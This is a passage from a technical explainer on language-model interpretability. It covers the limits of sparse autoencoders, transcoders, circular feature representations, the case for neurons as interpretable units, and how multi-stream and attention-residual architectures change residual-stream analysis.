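The part of the state that an SAE fails to reproduce, h − ĥ, can greatly affect the model's predictions. Researchers test this by putting ĥ back into the model in place of h. Bushnaq (2024), in a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing so at a single layer usually made the model predict the next token only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original compute. Papers often made the damage look small by reporting the loss on a linear scale, where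 a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0 but is much worse. Studies that trace computations through SAE features sometimes include the leftover error as a separate part, for which nobody has a description.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

The number of features an SAE finds depends partly on the size the researcher chooses, so even a perfect reconstruction would not show that it has found the model's own features. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that features split as the SAE gets larger. Their small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one had three, each for a different kind of base64 string.

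Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues described SAE features that seemed to detect a word's first letter but stayed off for some words that had their own features. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0), and the word "short" adds (0, 1), so its state is (1, 1). Two separate features would reproduce this state with activations that sum to 2. A single feature along (0.71, 0.71) reproduces it with an activation of 1.41, which incurs a smaller penalty. The SAE can therefore learn a "short" feature that already includes the first letter, and a "starts with S" feature that is silent on "short". Anyone using the second feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it.

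The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same data from an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that the SAEs shared just 30% of their features. SAEs that kept a fixed number of activations were less consistent across seeds than those trained with the penalty above.

SAEs have also done poorly in comparisons with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features for 113 datasets, including under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. These classifiers sometimes beat ordinary probes on the hidden states, but not consistently. In AxBench, a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, difference-of-means directions detected concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting was the best way to steer the model. Both comparisons used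 concepts that people had already labelled, so they don't measure how well SAEs help find unlabelled concepts, which is their main purpose.

A plausible description is weak evidence for such a suggestion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite findings that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard statistical analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against an explicit alternative. For an SAE, the obvious alternative is an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model.

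### Transcoders

An SAE describes a state, so it can show that a "Texas" feature is active after an MLP without showing what the MLP responded to. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates the MLP. It receives the MLP's input u, and its decoder has to reproduce the MLP's output:

f = ReLU(W_enc u + c)

loss = ‖MLP(u) − (W_dec f + b)‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each transcoder feature reads with one vector and writes another. A feature that writes "Texas" might read strongly from directions for "Dallas" and "state", with an offset c that keeps it inactive unless both are present. Because both vectors are fixed, the virtual weights described earlier also connect transcoder features in different layers, and these weights are the same for every text, apart from normalisation. SAE features at two layers have no such fixed connection, because the real MLP between them is nonlinear.

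Ameisen and colleagues introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025. In these, a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chain of features when several layers in a row strengthen the same feature.

Transcoders leave reconstruction errors too. They are also trained only to reproduce the MLP's output, so a transcoder can match the MLP on familiar text while computing the result in a different way. A connection between two transcoder features is therefore a hypothesis about the model until someone tests it by intervening on the model itself.

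### Circles and curves

Another problem is that some features need more than one direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle in their activations, and the months as points around another. When the researchers changed the positions on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during questions such as "Two days from Monday is", the models' answers changed accordingly.

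Suppose day k sits at an angle of k × 51.4 degrees, with Monday as day 0. Moving two days forward is then a rotation by about 103 degrees, and Sunday is next to Monday without any special rule. An SAE could give each day its own feature and reconstruct all seven states, but the list of features would omit the order of the days, which the calculation uses.

The difference also appears in steering. Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The point halfway between them, (0.05, 0.22), is close to the centre of the circle and doesn't represent any day. Moving a state from Monday to Thursday along the circle requires changing both coordinates together.

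A more elaborate example is counting characters, which a model must do to break lines at a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last break as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A straight line would need either very long vectors for high counts or very small gaps between neighbouring counts, and a winding curve avoids both. Sparse features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, with each feature active for a range of counts. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to another curve for the line width, so that the two align when the line is almost full.

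The circles rule out the assumption that every meaningful quantity has its own single direction, but they don't entirely contradict the linear hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The cosine and sine of a day's angle each have a direction, and the state is a weighted sum of those two directions. The circles are also consistent with the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension reported earlier.

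### The case for going back to neurons

SAEs and transcoders became popular because neurons seemed unusable. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that the two are different. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features and the features don't interfere.

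*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers have diagnosed superposition far too often. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of the original evidence. The best-known example came from the image model InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to use. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

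The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, a network whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. If a shortage of neurons forced networks into superposition, the small versions should have had the most mixing.

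Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models often acquire odd-looking meanings by starting with one meaning and expanding from it. A neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". SwiGLU activations can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and these two signs, called poles, can mean different things. In a rough audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

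The two percentages measure different things, and Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata would call that an offshoot, while someone who expects one neat concept per neuron would call it a second meaning.

### What the neuron studies measured

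Arora and colleagues had already found a technical reason why neurons looked bad in earlier comparisons. Researchers had often compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream, instead of with the hidden units inside the MLP. The architecture gives the output coordinates no special status, but it applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately.

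The study looked for small sets of units that decide whether Llama-3.1-8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". It scored each unit by how much its activation changed when the subject became singular, multiplied by the estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verbs. It then kept the highest-scoring units and set the others to their average values. Two numbers measure success. With m as the logit difference,

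faithfulness = (m with only the chosen units − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none)

Completeness applies the same formula to the units left after removing the chosen ones, and should be close to zero. For example, if the model favours "are" by 4 when intact, by 3.8 with only the chosen units, by 0.2 with only the remaining units, and by 0 with every unit averaged, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

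Sets of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of output coordinates that performed equally well. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, which holds normalisation scales, attention patterns and gates constant for each text, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, making them as sparse as the SAE features. This count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Small groups of neurons also had identifiable roles in a harder task, such as mapping a city to its state before the model named the capital, and changing their activations changed the answer. This is evidence that neurons are good units for tracing particular decisions, but it does not establish what any of them does across all text.

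Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) address that broader claim in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the model caused them and which used them. Most neurons had one such group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second use connected with tornadoes.

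They tested their written descriptions by giving them to a language model that had to predict the neuron's behaviour. It distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron's strong activations were replaced with simulated ones, this undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by switching the neuron off. The simulation is the more demanding test, because a description containing little more than "Colorado" would do well against random text even if it couldn't separate real activations from near misses.

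testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results rest on, and suggests repeating the tests with patterns a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, and attempts to break its safety training. Unusual inputs are where an explanation would be most useful, and a neuron with one clear use on ordinary text might behave differently there.

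The sparsity figure also depends on the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire left out the shared expert, a part of the MLP that processes every token. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. inneratom-ai also applied the limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. In the other three families of models without experts, the number rose between 1.4-fold and 6-fold. An explanation of one token therefore has to cover more neurons in a larger model, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

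Weak activations remain a gap in this work. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) found that different concepts could occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation, and that editing only one range damaged other concepts much less than disabling the whole neuron. The natural unit may therefore be smaller than a neuron. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave better explanations than neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012. This is evidence against using neurons as the unit in every model, but it hardly counts against Cammarata's view, which attributes much of the mess to older architectures.

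### What a neuron writes

Most studies label a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (November 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. In their example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). The neuron looks clearly polysemantic if judged only by the texts that activate it, and an automatic description of those texts doesn't mention the name.

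They used the Jacobian lens to read the vectors that neurons write, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative would not be counted, so this result does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The lens could also miss a second contribution that has no word or that only matters in particular contexts.

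Shone and Dunlap also tested whether later layers treat a neuron's output differently, since that output stays in the stream. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The direction for a concept can still turn considerably across the layers where it forms, as found earlier, because that direction is a total that changes as more neurons add to it.

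Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so information can be spread over many neurons without superposition. For example, a fact about a landmark could depend on separate neurons for its city, country and type of building, and each would still be readable.

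Neurons seem useful in practice, but they don't replace labelled data. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons to detect harmful text without training anything. These neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, the same kind of baseline that SAEs had struggled to beat. As steering vectors, the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods.

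### Readable neurons in a dense stream

The residual stream could use superposition even if neurons are legible. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream must compress more because all layers share it, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Correcting the resulting errors would probably take more neurons than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into parts and finds fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. Apart from that result, the argument rests on theory and toy models.

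The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. If a token needs 286,000 neurons, about 4,600 of them write to the stream at each layer, so by the middle of the network neurons have added more than 140,000 vectors to a state of 5,376 numbers. These vectors must overlap heavily. They far outnumber the 100 active features in the earlier calculation, although many neurons probably write similar vectors and so represent fewer features than their number suggests.

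A researcher who records the neurons' activations can still list these contributions exactly, without training a second network. But the list is long, and a later layer receives only the sum. To explain what that layer responds to, the researcher needs to know which directions it reads, and a single direction can pick up small amounts from thousands of neurons.

Neurons also account only for what the MLPs write. Attention heads write to the same stream, but no nonlinear function acts separately on each number in a head's value vector, so the reason to expect neurons to be natural units doesn't apply to those numbers. Dividing up what attention writes requires another method.

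## What becomes of the residual stream in newer architectures?

Most of the methods in earlier sections rely on the ordinary residual connection adding every update to the stream with a weight of one. Some large models no longer work this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes several parallel streams with learned connections between them. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each layer sets how much weight to give each earlier update.

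Newer architectures change the residual stream mainly because, as described earlier, each new update becomes a smaller part of the growing sum. In scaling experiments, *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary model needed 1.30 times as much training compute to match DeepSeek's design and 1.35 times as much to match Kimi's.

### One formula for the different designs

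The designs are easiest to compare if each attention or MLP sub-layer has its own number, so that Llama-3.1-8B has 64. Let u₀ be a token's embedding, uᵢ the update from sub-layer i, and xₗ the vector that sub-layer l reads, before normalisation. Then

xₗ = c(l, 0) u₀ + c(l, 1) u₁ + … + c(l, l − 1) uₗ₋₁

*Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) derives an expansion of this kind for many designs, which differ in how they set the weights c.

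| Design | Weight c(l, i) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 1 |
| Hyper-connections | rₗ Mₗ₋₁ … Mᵢ₊₁ wᵢ |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | The same, with limits on r, M and w |
| Attention residuals | softmax over i of qₗ · norm(uᵢ) |

### Hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections in 2024. Each token has n parallel streams, often four, which form an n-by-d matrix X with one stream per row. A sub-layer reads from the streams and then updates them:

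xₗ = rₗ Xₗ₋₁

Xₗ = Mₗ Xₗ₋₁ + wₗ uₗ

The read weights rₗ are n numbers that combine the streams into one vector of the usual width. The sub-layer turns this vector into its update uₗ. The write weights wₗ, also n numbers, set how much of the update each stream receives. The n-by-n matrix Mₗ mixes what the streams already hold. Each of the three has a learned constant part and a part the model computes from the current state.

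Suppose there are two streams and sub-layer 1 writes its update to them with weights 1 and 0.5. If M₂ has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), mixing changes these weights to 0.9 and 0.6. If sub-layer 3 then reads the streams with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the update enters its input with a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87.

The original design does not limit M, so small enlargements can compound. A matrix that enlarged the streams by 14% at each sub-layer would enlarge them about 2,600-fold over 60 sub-layers. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured gains of up to about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections, and the model's loss jumped at around step 12,000 of training.

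### DeepSeek's constraint

Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek solved this by requiring M to be doubly stochastic, meaning no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The matrix in the example is doubly stochastic. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones because the rows add up to 1, so mixing can't make the streams explode. Mixing also leaves the average over the streams unchanged, because the columns add up to 1. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

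To produce such a matrix, the model exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the combined gain reached about 1.6 in the 27-billion-parameter model. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) avoids this error by building M as a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Xie and colleagues' model ended training with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary version's, and they report that four streams add 6.7% to training time.

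The constraint also preserves much of the additive account. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, proved that the average of the streams, x̄, follows

x̄ₗ = x̄ₗ₋₁ + w̄ₗ uₗ

where w̄ₗ is the average write weight, a number between 0 and 2. This is an ordinary residual stream, except that the model rescales each update once, when writing it.

Differences between the streams fade instead. In the two-stream example, mixing reduces the difference between the update's weights from 0.5 to 0.3, and ten such steps would reduce it to 0.003. Trained models behave similarly. Xie and colleagues multiplied the mixing matrices of 30 or more successive layers, and Li and colleagues point out that every entry of the product was between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the 0.25 that a plain average of four streams would give. Late layers therefore receive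 early updates almost entirely through the average, and the differences between streams come mostly from recent updates.

### Attention residuals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the running sum altogether. Their model, from the Kimi team, stores the embedding and all the updates as separate vectors, and each sub-layer reads a weighted average of them:

c(l, i) = exp(qₗ · norm(uᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · norm(uⱼ))

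This is attention across layers at a single token position. The query qₗ is a learned vector, the same for every text, so the weights differ between texts only because the updates differ. Raschka explains in *Attention Residuals* that the queries start at zero, so all stored vectors have equal weight at the beginning of training.

Storing every update takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. It adds updates as usual within each group of layers and applies the learned weights only to the groups' totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with eight sub-layers per group. At that group size, a model with 64 sub-layers would store at most nine vectors per token, including the embedding.

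In a small example, the embedding is (1, 0), the attention update is (0, 2) and the MLP update is (2, −1). The MLP update is the sum of (2, 0) from neuron A and (0, −1) from neuron B. In a second text, neuron B writes (0, 1) instead, and everything else stays the same. The next sub-layer has the query (0, 1).

In the first text, the normalised updates are (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1.26, −0.63), so their scores are 0, 1.41 and −0.63. Softmax turns these into the weights in the third row.

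| Design and text | Embedding | Attention | MLP | Vector read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum, first text | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Ordinary sum, second text | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| Attention residuals, first text | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 | (0.37, 1.36) |
| Attention residuals, second text | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.27 | (0.68, 1.45) |

Neuron A writes the same vector in both texts, but its contribution to the first coordinate rises from 0.19 to 0.54 because neuron B changed the direction of the update they share. The virtual weight between neuron A and a later neuron is therefore no longer fixed. Normalisation already makes such connections vary in an ordinary model, but it multiplies all contributions by the same factor. Here the MLP's weight rises from 13% to 46% of the attention update's weight.

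### What remains of the additive account

The vector that a sub-layer reads is still exactly a weighted sum of earlier updates. Researchers can record the weights for one text and divide the vector, or a logit, among the components that contributed to it. Ouyang and colleagues stress that this decomposition describes a single run and is not a linear model or a Jacobian. Changing one update can change the weights of the others, so the recorded weights don't show what would happen if a component were removed.

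Attention residuals also let each layer weight earlier updates differently, whereas in a standard residual stream an update stays in place until a later layer cancels it. An update can get almost no weight at one layer and a lot at a later one, so a low weight at one depth doesn't mean that the model has discarded the information. A massive activation doesn't necessarily dominate every later layer, but it still can, because the softmax scores ignore an update's length and the weighted average does not. For example, an update of length 1,000 with a weight of 0.05 still contributes a vector of length 50.

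In *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each write scales down what a stream already holds, as in highway networks, so older updates shrink. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) cuts the vectors into slices, typically eight, and gives each slice its own softmax. Each update then has one weight per slice, so the weighting can change its direction as well as its length. Rotating all the hidden states would mix the slices, so this architecture, unlike the ordinary transformer, gives the coordinate axes a special role.

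Whether the model stores updates or accumulated states also matters, because a weighted average of ordinary accumulated states can never give more weight to a later update than to an earlier one. Suppose a layer gives a weight of 0.3 to the state after one update and 0.7 to the state after two. Both states contain the first update, so it gets a total weight of 1, while the second gets 0.7.

*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) reports that attention over accumulated states became almost uniform in deep layers, with a largest weight of about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for attention over updates. The paper presents this as a flaw in Kimi's method, which had to be reimplemented from the published description. But several other papers, including the later one on multi-head attention residuals, describe Kimi's method as storing updates, so the result is better evidence against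 storing accumulated states than against Kimi's method.

### What "the activation at layer l" now means

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state is both everything that later layers receive at a position and the vector that the next sub-layer reads. The new designs separate these roles. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes each design by what it stores and how its layers read and write, which gives three possible meanings for a layer's activation.

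| Design | Stored state of one token | Vector a sub-layer reads | Update it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One vector | The stored vector | One vector |
| Hyper-connections | n vectors | Weighted sum of the streams | One vector |
| Attention residuals | A list that grows with depth | Weighted average of the list | One vector |

With four streams and a width of 4,096, the stored state has 16,384 numbers per token. A text's activations at one layer then form a T-by-n-by-d array instead of a T-by-d matrix.

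The distinction is especially important for patching because, in the newer designs, replacing the vector that one sub-layer reads changes only that sub-layer's update, and the original information can still reach later layers by other routes. To block those routes, a researcher must replace all the streams or the whole stored list.

### Adapting lenses, probes and similarity measures

Tools such as *MicroLens* (2026), which displays the residual stream as a grid of cells that users can read and edit, require one vector per token and layer. To use a logit lens with hyper-connections, a researcher must first reduce the streams to one vector. Averaging them is a natural choice under DeepSeek's constraint, because the average behaves like an ordinary residual stream, but this removes the differences between streams, and those differences hold recent updates. A tuned lens could instead learn a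 map from all n × d numbers.

The Jacobian lens requires a derivative with respect to the full stored state. With attention residuals, a researcher could also differentiate with respect to a single update, counting its effect on every later layer that reads it. A derivative with respect to a sub-layer's input would miss the information that bypasses that sub-layer.

A probe can use one stream, the average of the streams, or all of them together. With four streams of width 4,096, a linear probe on all of them has 16,385 parameters, so it can overfit more easily than an ordinary probe. If a probe on one stream fails, the property may still be in another. Transcoders and descriptions of individual neurons need less adaptation because each MLP still reads and writes vectors of width d, although the connections between MLPs change.

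CKA can compare streams within a layer or complete states between layers. The effective-depth reference given earlier assumes a plain sum of updates. Attention residuals with equal weights would give the same reference, because they only divide each sum by its number of terms, which doesn't affect CKA. If the weights differ, researchers need to calculate a new reference.

### Experiments on multi-stream models

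Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained and released a 781-million-parameter model with DeepSeek's design and four streams. In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups of similar streams, as measured by CKA, and the groups became less distinct towards the final layers.

To find out whether similar streams are interchangeable, the researchers set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and measured how much of the damage to the next-token distribution this undid:

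recovery = 1 − (change with one stream restored) / (change with both removed)

If removing both streams changes the distribution by 2 and restoring one reduces the change to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. When streams 0 and 2 were removed, restoring either one gave an average recovery of 75 to 81%, so they are largely redundant. When streams 1 and 3 were removed, restoring stream 3 gave a recovery of 82%, but restoring stream 1 gave only 67%. Streams with similar activations can therefore differ in how much the model depends on them.

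The study held the mixing weights at their original values, so it did not measure any effect of the removal on them. The model was also weak. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that it could answer them correctly, so the study measured changes in the whole distribution instead of tracing individual facts.

*Dual Attention Residuals* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used interventions to compare designs with two streams. It reports that some alternatives to its method had redundant streams or relied much more on one stream than the other. Its largest model had 7 billion parameters. Neither study tested DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to the largest models with these designs.

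Other released models use related methods. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the documentation for Hy4-preview describes identity hyper-connections, which leave the streams unmixed between writes. Without mixing, c(l, i) is just the dot product of the read weights rₗ and the write weights wᵢ.

### Looped transformers

Looped transformers run some blocks more than once, so a layer number is ambiguous and a researcher has to give both the block and the pass. Ouyang and colleagues use a layout in which a few opening blocks run once, a shared group of blocks runs several times, and a few closing blocks run once. A model with 2 opening blocks, 4 shared blocks that run 6 times, and 2 closing blocks stores 8 blocks but runs 28 in total.

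With ordinary addition, the state is still the embedding plus one update per step. But each neuron in the shared blocks writes the same vector on every pass, scaled by its activation on that pass. If its activations on three passes are 2, 0 and 1, it adds three times its output vector in total. On later passes it can read what it wrote earlier. The virtual weight between two neurons in the shared blocks is the same for every pair of passes, apart from normalisation.

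Removing a shared block removes a step from every pass, so testing a single step requires changing the block's output on that pass only. A Jacobian lens needs a separate matrix for each pass through the block because the number of remaining steps differs.

Looping can also be combined with learned weights. Ouyang and colleagues' design keeps the input to the shared blocks at a weight of one and stores the blocks' updates separately. Each update's starting weight shrinks with age, so the total of these weights stays bounded however many passes the model makes. Attention then redistributes that total. In tests, the design had a lower loss than ordinary transformers of 191 million to 3 billion parameters that ran the same number of blocks, and it used 40 to 75% as many parameters.
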